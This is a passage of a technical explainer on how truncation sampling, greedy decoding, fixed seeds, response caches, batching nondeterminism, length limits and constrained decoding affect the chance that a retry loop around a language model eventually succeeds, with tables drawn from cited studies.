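Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 excluded less than half as many of the writers' tokens as top-p = 0.9, though both kept about the same number of candidate tokens on average. A minimum probability lets the rule keep more candidates where many words are plausible, which is where a writer's choice is hardest to predict. Locally typical sampling did no better than top-p at a comparable setting, and at 0.2 it excluded 54.9% of the writers' tokens. The best rule in the table still excluded one token in 24.

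The exclusion rate stayed close to the share of probability each rule removed. Top-p = 0.9, for example, kept 92% of the models' probability on average and 91% of the writers' tokens. A model sampling without truncation would therefore choose tokens outside the kept set about as often as the human writers did.

Truncation excludes tokens from content words, such as nouns and verbs, more often than tokens from function words, such as "the" and "of". Garcés Arias and colleagues studied this in 600 texts with three smaller GPT-2 models. With top-k = 10, the exclusion rate was 42.4% for content words and 12.0% for function words. Raising k to 50 lowered the rates to 24.4% and 2.7%, which recovered most of the excluded function words but only slightly more than two fifths of the excluded content words. The pattern held for every model and type of text. It may make checks that look for a particular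 name or technical term harder to pass, though the study didn't test any such task.

### From single tokens to whole passages

A modest exclusion rate could make most passages impossible to produce. If a rule excludes each token independently with a probability of 8%, the chance that a 50-token passage contains no excluded token is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. That chance is about 14% at the 3.9% exclusion rate for top-p = 0.95, and about 0.005% at the 18.1% rate for top-k = 10.

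These figures are illustrations, not measured rates for passages. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so the rate for tokens doesn't determine how many whole passages are possible. With 50-token passages and an average exclusion rate of 8%, the share of intact passages could range from 0%, if every passage contained four excluded tokens, to 92%, if all the exclusions fell in 8% of the passages. Some clustering seems likely, since an article full of obscure names will contain more unlikely tokens than a routine news report. That would leave more passages intact than if exclusions were independent.

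Even if the rate for passages were measured, it would only describe the chance of reproducing one person's text word for word. It wouldn't be a failure rate for tasks, because a check may accept many texts. The study also used English prose and models without instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to answer requests. A model trained to write programs may concentrate its probability on far fewer continuations.

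Experiments with mathematics questions suggest that excluding one wording usually doesn't prevent a model from reaching the answer. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran pairs of truncation rules on the same question with linked random choices. The two samplers produced identical text until one chose a token that the other excluded. On 200 grade-school problems with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, outputs from top-p = 0.95 and min-p = 0.05 diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of cases and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%.

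The accuracies were much closer than the texts, differing by at most about 2.4 percentage points within each of eight pairs of samplers. In one example, the two texts diverged at the ninth step, but both reached the correct answer, 160. Even when average accuracies are similar, there could be a few questions that one of the samplers can never answer, so the results support the general point about alternative wordings but don't settle any particular case.

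### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers often measure repeated sampling with pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. As K grows, pass@K approaches the share of problems for which p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero. A setting that raises p on most problems but reduces it to zero on a few will therefore raise pass@K at small K but lower it at large K.

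At K = 1, the benefit of truncation depends on the model and the temperature. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on 50 questions from a grade-school mathematics benchmark and 50 from a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. They ran up to the length limit or never gave an answer. Every truncation rule that La Rosa tried on these six models improved accuracy at 1.3.

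The other seven models were more robust. La Rosa tested six of them with truncation, and no rule reliably improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, but each benchmark had only 50 questions, so the true gain could be as large as 9 points. An operator who uses such a model at an ordinary temperature may gain little from truncation in exchange for the responses it removes.

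*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) directly compares min-p settings at larger K. It uses Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered 648 questions that were difficult for it. It answered each one 500 times at every min-p setting, with a temperature of 1.5. The table gives some of the pass@K results, calculated by multiplying the paper's ratios by its baseline.

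| Min-p | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 64 | K = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no truncation) | 6.6% | 57.2% | 87.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.001 | 9.4% | 68.2% | 92.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 68.1% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 59.3% | 80.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 51.0% | 68.9% | 76.4% |

A min-p of 0.1 solved more questions than plain sampling in a single attempt, but after 384 attempts it was nine percentage points behind. About one question in ten remained unsolved, compared with about one in eighty without truncation. A min-p of 0.001 did better than plain sampling throughout, so mild truncation had no visible disadvantage within 384 attempts. Every setting from 0.001 upwards also shortened the average response by 35% to 46%, which made each attempt cheaper.

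The best setting differed between questions. Of the 648 questions, 24 had their highest success rate at a min-p of 0.7, which leaves very few tokens, and another 33 did best without truncation. In general, the harder a question was, the fewer tokens the best setting removed. At a min-p of 0.7, 576 questions had no correct answer in 500 attempts each, but this doesn't prove that p is zero for any of them.

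Results for a larger model, Mistral 7B Instruct, were less clear at large K. Orly and colleagues compared min-p = 0.0056 at a temperature of 2.0 with plain sampling at the best temperature for each K. On 617 difficult questions, truncation raised pass@1 from 6.2% to 7.3% and pass@64 from 72.5% to 78.6%. After 1,500 attempts, however, plain sampling had solved 99.2% of the questions, leaving 5 unsolved, while truncated sampling had solved 97.9%, leaving 13. Truncation might have made a few questions impossible to solve, but the difference was too uncertain to count under the test that Orly and colleagues had chosen in advance.

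Both experiments used small models, high temperatures and a test on which a guess can be right. A theorem prover offers no options to guess from, so truncation may rule out a correct proof more easily than a correct multiple-choice answer. But a theorem may have many proofs, and truncation would have to rule out all of them. The Hi-ToM results can't show which effect is larger.

If one sampler always keeps a subset of the tokens another keeps, it can't produce any response that the other can't. In the Qwen experiment, the software applied temperature first, so a min-p of 0.1 kept the same tokens as a min-p of about 0.03 on the original distribution. The default min-p in llama.cpp is 0.05 and acts before temperature, so it keeps a subset of those tokens. Any question that was truly impossible for Qwen at a min-p of 0.1 would also be impossible for the same model and prompt under llama.cpp's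 defaults.

Switching to a different truncation rule can make a possible response impossible, although loosening the same rule never does. With GPT-2, top-p = 0.95 kept one token after "My name" and more than ten thousand after "The", while top-k = 50 would keep fifty in both places. Each sampler can therefore produce responses that the other cannot, and a retry loop that fails under one may succeed under the other.

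## Greedy decoding, temperature zero and repeated seeds

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers. It picks the most probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the end token is the most probable.

Users usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature divides the logits, so the softmax formula is undefined at T = 0. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software usually treats zero as a request for greedy or nearly greedy decoding, because the distribution concentrates on the top token as T approaches zero. In their example, a customer-support agent chooses between four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table extends the example to lower temperatures.

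| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although no temperature above zero removes a token in exact arithmetic, a very low temperature can be equivalent to zero on a real machine. At T = 0.01, the second token's scaled logit is 115 below the first's. Softmax software usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, so it would compute exp(−115), which PyTorch rounds to zero in single precision.

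An exact tie for the highest probability doesn't add variety either, because greedy software typically picks whichever tied token comes first in the vocabulary. The softmax formula would instead divide the probability equally between the tied tokens as T approaches zero.

### One response for each prompt

In exact computation, greedy decoding picks the same tokens every time it is given the same prompt, so its support contains a single response. The success probability p is one if the check accepts that response and zero if it doesn't, so a loop that resends an unchanged prompt either succeeds on the first attempt or never succeeds.

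With greedy decoding, a model that solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in one attempt will still solve only 60% after ten attempts. The constant-p formula with p = 0.6 would predict that about one task in 10,000 remains unsolved.

Published code contains loops that could have this problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, found 68 cases in which a path could repeat with no effective limit. In one project, LiteRAG, the program repeatedly requests a plan from a model until it can parse the output. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, one unparseable plan would keep such a loop running forever.

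Greedy decoding may miss a response that is quite likely. In one example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and looked for the next 50. The model ranked each of the first 36 target tokens first, but it ranked the 37th second, so greedy decoding chose a different token there and produced a different ending. Every later token of the target ranked first, so the model would have completed the passage if it had chosen the correct 37th token.

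With top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 1, the same model produces the whole target 16.2% of the time. A retry loop would need about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts would give it a 95% chance of success. The target would have been possible even with k = 2.

The target was also more probable overall than the response greedy decoding produced. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable response. The example counts only one exact text as a success. A greedy response would be more likely to pass a check that accepts many answers.

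### Beam search, fixed seeds and cached responses

Beam search keeps several partial responses at once. With a beam width of 4, it extends each of four partial responses with every possible next token, keeps the four most probable results, and repeats. It then returns the most probable finished response. Beam search might have found the target in the Pythia example by keeping the second-ranked token for long enough. But standard beam search uses no random numbers, so the same request always produces the same result. Some software can return all the finished candidates, which lets a loop check several responses, but a retry produces the same ones.

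Ordinary sampling can also repeat itself, because its random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random number generator. This algorithm produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. To choose a token, the sampler can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each token, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and pick the token whose section contains the next number. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling is a deterministic function of its inputs once the generator's state, model, prompt, settings and numerical environment are all fixed.

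Suppose tokens A and B have next-token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.22, so the sampler assigns A the range from 0 to 0.50 and B the range from 0.50 to 0.72. If a seed produces 0.6 as its first number, the sampler picks B. If the loop sends the same seed with every attempt, the sampler picks B every time, and the rest of the response repeats as well. Fixing the seed leaves only one possible response, even though every token had a positive probability beforehand.

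A response cache has the same effect. It stores the response to a request and returns it when an identical request arrives, without calling the model. If the stored response failed the check, it will fail again until the cache entry expires or the loop bypasses the cache. (A key-value cache is different. It stores intermediate calculations to speed up generation, so the model still chooses each token.)

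The table compares these cases for an unchanged request, where p is the success probability of one attempt with fresh random numbers.

| How the loop repeats the request | Chance that n attempts all fail | With p = 0.2 and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers each time | (1 − p)ⁿ | 1.2% |
| The same seed each time | 1 − p | 80% |
| A cache that keeps the first response | 1 − p | 80% |

Adding the attempt number to the seed gives each attempt different random numbers and still lets an operator reproduce the run. Seeding the generator once at the start of the program also works, as long as it isn't reset between attempts. But if the program crashes and restarts with the original seed, it will repeat the same series of failures.

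### Why temperature-zero services vary

Commercial services can return different responses to the same request even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 distinct texts among 1,000 temperature-zero completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

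All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token they split, with 992 continuing with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two texts differ by a token, the model is working from different contexts, so later tokens can differ too.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model's logits come from very long sums, so a different order of addition can change them slightly.

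Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. People often attribute this variation to a graphics processor's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the cause in ordinary language-model inference, where repeating exactly the same calculation gives the same result.

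Differences in hardware and software have similar effects. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that changing only the code that computes a model's attention layers altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. The variation can also change whether an answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was up to 9% with the 16-bit number format bfloat16, but close to zero with 32-bit numbers.

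A retry at temperature zero can succeed where the first attempt failed. Operators whose loops have recovered this way may have good reason to think retrying works.

### Why this variation can't guarantee success

The usual argument that a retry loop will eventually succeed requires the chance of success to stay at or above some fixed positive number, and batch effects don't guarantee that. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, describe the numerical changes as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than random noise. In their tests on a small model, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three.

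Batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps for 256-token sequences, but at none for 512-token sequences, whatever the batch size tested. A loop running alone on a private server may also have a batch size of one every time, so its attempts would be identical. On a shared server, attempts made seconds apart are likely to run under similar traffic, so it is hard to treat them as independent.

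Even when the logits change, few tokens can overtake the top one. Suppose batching changes each logit by at most ε. The top token's logit can fall by ε and the runner-up's can rise by ε, so their order can change only if they started within 2ε of each other. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 steps processed alone and in batches of 32, using the 16-bit format float16. The top token changed at 62 steps, and at all 62 the gap between the top two logits was less than 0.05, so the top token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. The top token didn't change at any of the 31,235 steps with a wider gap.

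The less precise bfloat16 format allows larger changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, the top token changed at 320 steps with bfloat16, at 45 with float16 and at none with 32-bit numbers. But 99.9% of the changes to the gap with bfloat16 were no larger than 0.375, so the runner-up could usually overtake the top token only if the top token was less than about 1.5 times as probable. If a necessary token has a probability of 0.2 and the top token has 0.7, batching is very unlikely to change which one is chosen.

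*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in five larger models, where batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of greedy choices. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the alternatives ranked below 50th. Near-ties are therefore the usual source of variation, but they may not explain every case.

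Thinking Machines Lab eliminated this variation by replacing the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were then identical. The batch-invariant kernels were slower, however. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support for the same approach in SGLang, another widely used program for serving models.

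A check that accepted only completions with "New York City" at the point where the Feynman texts diverged would have passed about one attempt in 125 with the traffic during that experiment. If an administrator then turned on batch-invariant kernels to make results reproducible, every attempt would return the same completion. If that completion had "Queens" instead, the retry loop would never succeed again, even with the same prompt, model and temperature.

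### Agents that repeat a failed action

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as calls to a search tool, and reads each result before choosing the next. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested what happens when a greedy agent retries from an unchanged context. The agent used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and had up to six steps for each of 24 office tasks. When the software deleted each failed action and its error message before the next attempt, 80% of the agent's failed actions were exact copies of earlier failures. This is close to the maximum of 83% for a task with six failures, where all but the first can be repeats.

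Keeping the failed action and error message in the context reduced the repeats to 31%. Because each failure now changed the context, the model could choose something else, but it still tended to copy the failed action it had just read. In a separate test, Gumaan calculated how likely six small models were to repeat a failed call when choosing between four candidate actions. Recording the failure raised the average probability from 0.06 to 0.54. Greedy decoding then reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others, so these results may not carry over to much larger models.

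Larger models do repeat failed actions. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash, when choosing one action at a time, repeated an identical tool call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes web agents that keep clicking the same ineffective button. A model that gives an action a probability of 0.95 will also repeat it most of the time, so these repeats don't show that the models had no chance of choosing another action.

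An environment that doesn't respond to failed actions can make repetition more likely. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle. When it pushed a locked joint, nothing moved, so its next observation was the same as the last. Trials with more repeated action sequences tended to have lower success rates. Moderate errors in the observations seemed to reduce the repetition. These errors can change the prompt even when the puzzle stays the same.

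Random sampling doesn't always break the pattern either. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. These agents also got stuck repeating failed actions, even at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. But when the researchers sampled again from a stuck state, plausible alternatives appeared among the candidates. More attempts could eventually have selected one, whereas a greedy agent in an unchanged context would have repeated the failed action every time.

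## Attempts that never finish, and length limits

A retry loop starts a new attempt only after the current one ends. An attempt ends when the sampler picks the end token, but a truncation rule can exclude that token like any other. If the rule excludes it at every step, the model keeps writing, so there is never a finished response to check and the loop never makes a second attempt.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and an end token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at every step. Without truncation, a response is ten tokens long on average, and the probability that it goes on forever is zero. With top-k = 2, the sampler keeps only A and B, so no response ever ends.

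### Consistent models and incomplete decoding

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves a formal version of this observation. It calls a model consistent if the model has zero probability of producing an infinitely long response. Giving the end token a positive probability at every step isn't enough to make a model consistent. If that probability were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all responses would never end.

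If the end token's probability always stays above some fixed positive number ξ, the chance that a response continues past t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Welleck and colleagues show that such a number exists if the internal values from which a model computes its logits are bounded. Common design features, such as layer normalisation, keep them bounded.

A decoding algorithm is incomplete if it gives at least one token a probability of zero at every step. Greedy decoding and beam search are incomplete, and so is top-k sampling when k is smaller than the vocabulary size. Top-p sampling is incomplete if the least likely token always has a probability below 1 − p. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least likely token has a probability of at most 0.00002, so top-p sampling is incomplete for any p below 0.99998.

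The theorem is that there is a consistent model from which an incomplete algorithm, which chooses only among the most likely tokens, produces an infinitely long response with probability one. The proof constructs a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the text so far from one step to the next. Its weights always give ordinary tokens positive logits and the end token a negative one. The end token therefore ranks last at every step, so an algorithm that drops even one token drops the end token. Because the values in the summary are bounded, however, the end token's probability never falls below a fixed positive value, so without truncation the model stops with probability one.

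This proves that such a model can exist, but not that any model in use behaves this way.

### Early measurements

Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models, but the results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny by current standards. Two of them were a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory for earlier text. The team trained both on Wikipedia sentences and then had them continue ten-token openings. The table gives the share of continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

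| Decoding | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p = 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p = 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

With greedy decoding, 37.9% of continuations from the smallest version of GPT-2 reached a limit of 500 tokens. No finite test can prove that a response would never end, and 500 tokens is a low limit. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) reports a similar test with a limit of 1,000 tokens, which 27% of greedy continuations reached.

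In the same test, 25% of continuations reached the limit with top-p = 0.2, but none did with top-k = 2. This is probably because top-p = 0.2 keeps only one token whenever the most likely token has a probability above 0.2, so it often behaves like greedy decoding, while top-k = 2 always keeps two tokens.

### Making sure that a response can end

The simplest fix is to add the end token to the kept set at every step. In the three-token example, top-k = 2 would then keep all three tokens. Since truncation never makes a kept token less likely, the bound (1 − ξ)ᵗ applies again. When Welleck and colleagues tried this, at most 0.04% of continuations still reached the 1,500-token limit, which they attribute to the limit being finite. A response may still repeat itself before it stops, but the retry loop then gets a failed response and can try again. Greedy decoding needs a different fix because it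 takes only the top token.

Their other repair replaces the model with a self-terminating one, in which the end token's probability rises with every token and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ at step t, where ε is a small number that the designer sets. After about 0.69/ε tokens, this minimum exceeds one half. The end token is then more likely than any other token, so greedy decoding must stop. With ε = 0.001, that happens after about 693 tokens.

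A self-terminating GPT-2 reached the 500-token limit in none of its greedy continuations. But its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. Choi and colleagues suspected that the steady rise was the problem. After "I am a boy", a sentence may end or may continue with ", and you are a girl". Once the writer has continued, the probability of ending should drop sharply, and a self-terminating model can't lower it. Their non-monotonic version keeps the rising minimum but lets the probability move freely above it:

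P(end at step t) = fₜ + λₜ(1 − fₜ), with fₜ = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

The model computes λₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the text so far. With ε = 0.00001, perplexity was 20.69, compared with 20.72 for ordinary GPT-2, but 23% of greedy continuations still reached 1,000 tokens. The theoretical guarantee takes effect too late to be useful at this value of ε, because the minimum probability of ending the text doesn't reach one half until about 69,000 tokens, and GPT-2 can process only 1,024.

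A larger ε would end responses sooner but make long answers less likely. When a program samples from either kind of self-terminating model without truncation, the chance that a response exceeds n tokens is at most (1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2). Even with ε = 0.00001, this bound is less than 1% for 1,000 tokens and about two in a billion for 2,000. A retry loop whose task needs a 2,000-token answer would have almost no chance of success with such a model.

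### Repetition in current reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and some get stuck repeating it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They classed a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. Each response could use up to 30,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results at temperature zero.

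| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Pipis and colleagues still call temperature a stopgap. At high temperatures, OpenThinker3-1.5B rarely looped, but its responses were much longer than those of QwQ-32B, the model whose responses it was trained on.

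They also found that a model's next-token distribution looks fairly normal when a loop begins and becomes more concentrated as the text repeats. Truncation can then prevent the sampler from leaving the loop. Once every token in the repeated passage has a probability above 0.95, top-p = 0.95 keeps only that token at each step, so the sampler has to continue the passage. Without truncation, it could still pick another token.

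The Phi-4 models often gave an answer and then endlessly repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A retry loop that waits for the end token would never check that answer.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Circular Reasoning* that loops start when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and that models repeat ideas before they repeat wording. Software that checks for repeated text will therefore detect loops late.

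*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a newer model's response reaches 20,000 tokens. The prompts were 40-token sequences generated from random numbers, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. All the models in the table were tested on the same distribution of prompts, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default sampling, while the others used greedy decoding.

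| Model | Probability of reaching 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "high" reasoning effort | 0.03% |

The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Claude, which makes its figure hard to compare with the others. On more normal questions, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of responses from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B reached a limit of about 8,000 tokens without finishing, compared with about 6% for the smaller Gemma-4-12B. That test used an experimental prompting method, which probably contributed to the unfinished responses.

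Training can also leave a model poor at stopping. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose developers continued its training on documents separated by end tokens. They left those tokens out of the training loss, so this stage did not train the model to predict them. The model often gave the correct short answer and then kept writing, so the scoring program rejected the response.

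### How endless attempts affect the loop

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, runs forever with probability q, and otherwise fails and lets the loop try again. Attempts are independent, and p and q stay the same. The loop succeeds on the first attempt with probability p, on the second with probability (1 − p − q)p, on the third with probability (1 − p − q)²p, and so on. If p and q aren't both zero, the sum is

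P(the loop eventually succeeds) = p / (p + q).

With p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, this is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. One loop in five gets stuck in an attempt that never ends, even though each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The usual argument gives a success probability of one because it assumes that every failed attempt ends.

The same q makes the retry loop fail more often on harder tasks. If p is 0.001 and q is still 0.05, the retry loop succeeds only about 2% of the time. Harder tasks may also have a higher q. In the study by Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B at temperature zero looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, because they tended to get stuck after finding an answer.

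If a program runs its attempts in parallel, an endless attempt can't hold up the others, but it keeps using processor time until something stops it.

### What a length limit changes

Most programs set a maximum number of tokens for each response. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this limit as a fallback for when the end token doesn't appear, and *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) lists reaching it among the common ways for a generation program to fail. With a limit, q is zero, because an attempt that would have run forever becomes an ordinary failure and the loop can go on to the next attempt.

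The limit also reduces the probability of every longer complete response to zero. If the check rejects unfinished text, the success probability falls to the total probability of the accepted responses that fit. In the example with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, suppose the shortest accepted response has 1,200 tokens, and accepted responses of up to 2,000 tokens have a total probability of 0.12, those between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens add 0.06, and those between 8,000 and 30,000 add the remaining 0.02.

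| Length limit | Success probability per attempt | Chance that the loop eventually succeeds | Average attempts when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 80% | 4 |
| 30,000 tokens | 0.20 | 100% | 5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.18 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.12 | 100% | 8.3 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0% | Never succeeds |

A loop with a limit of 8,000 tokens may use fewer tokens overall than one with a limit of 30,000, even though it needs more attempts. Every attempt that would never finish runs to the limit, which adds 1,500 tokens to the average attempt at 30,000 but only 400 at 8,000. Lowering the limit further saves more tokens per attempt, but once the limit is too low for any acceptable response, retries can never succeed. A time limit works the same way, except that the number of tokens it allows depends on the server's speed.

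A check may accept text that the limit has cut off. One that only looks for a correct number could pass a Phi-4 response that gives the answer and then repeats itself until it reaches the limit. Here the limit raises the probability of success. A check that needs a closing bracket or the last line of a program would reject this kind of unfinished response.

### Reasoning tokens and the same budget

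When a limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, even a short answer can fail to fit. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and the answer needs 50, including the end token, the model must finish its reasoning within 3,950 tokens. Without truncation, it always has some chance of doing so, though perhaps a negligible one. A truncation rule can remove that chance by excluding the token that closes the reasoning throughout those 3,950 tokens.

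Eshra and colleagues found that in nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached their token limit, hidden reasoning had used the entire budget and the service returned no visible text. A retry loop that records only the visible text would log an empty answer, which could easily be mistaken for a refusal or a network fault. If the loop also recorded the number of tokens used, anyone reading the log could see that the response had reached the limit and that another attempt with the same limit might do so again.

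## Constrained decoding and answers the constraint forbids

Constrained decoding also sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero, but it does so to enforce a rule about the output, such as the grammar of a programming language or the layout of a data file. It can remove even a token that the model strongly prefers. Developers use it partly to avoid retries caused by malformed data. But if the rule forbids every answer that the retry loop would accept, the success probability p is zero.

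### One step of constrained decoding

A component called the constraint checker enforces the rule while the model writes. (It is separate from the retry loop's own check, which usually tests the finished response.) Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe a cycle that repeats for every token:

1. The checker uses the text so far to work out which tokens may come next.
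2. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them probability zero. Programmers call this masking.
3. The sampler picks one of the remaining tokens, and the checker adds it to the text.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) defines the mask so that it allows a token if the resulting text can still be completed to satisfy the rule. The end token is allowed only if the text already satisfies the rule.

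Suppose the output must be a date in the form 2026-03-09 and the model has written "2026-1". The month needs a second digit, and it can only be 10, 11 or 12. The checker therefore forbids the digit 5 and also the hyphen, which the model rates most likely.

| Next token | "-" | "0" | "1" | "2" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After masking | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

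The rescaling is the same as for truncation, here with a total of 0.40.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it permits only valid outputs, and complete if it permits all of them. A date checker that accepted any two digits for the month would be complete but unsound, because it would permit month 15. One that accepted only months 01 to 09 would be sound but incomplete, so a retry loop using it could never succeed when the correct date was in December.

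Constraints can be too loose as well as too strict. For example, the date pattern in Koo and colleagues' speed tests permits month 19 and day 39.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking is sound if the checker applies the definition exactly. Every permitted token leaves the text completable, and the end token is permitted only when the text is complete, so every finished response is valid. The proof doesn't cover responses that never finish. The decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) addresses this by also forbidding tokens that would leave too little of the token budget to complete the text.

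For languages with complex type systems, a checker can't be both sound and complete. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) recommend prioritizing soundness because it guarantees that every finished output follows the rules. But there is reason to prefer completeness in a retry loop that has its own reliable check. If an unsound checker lets an invalid output through, the loop rejects it and tries again, whereas an incomplete checker may block the only outputs that could pass.

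Incompleteness alone doesn't make p zero, since the loop needs only one acceptable response that the checker permits and the sampler can produce.

### Grammars that cover part of a language

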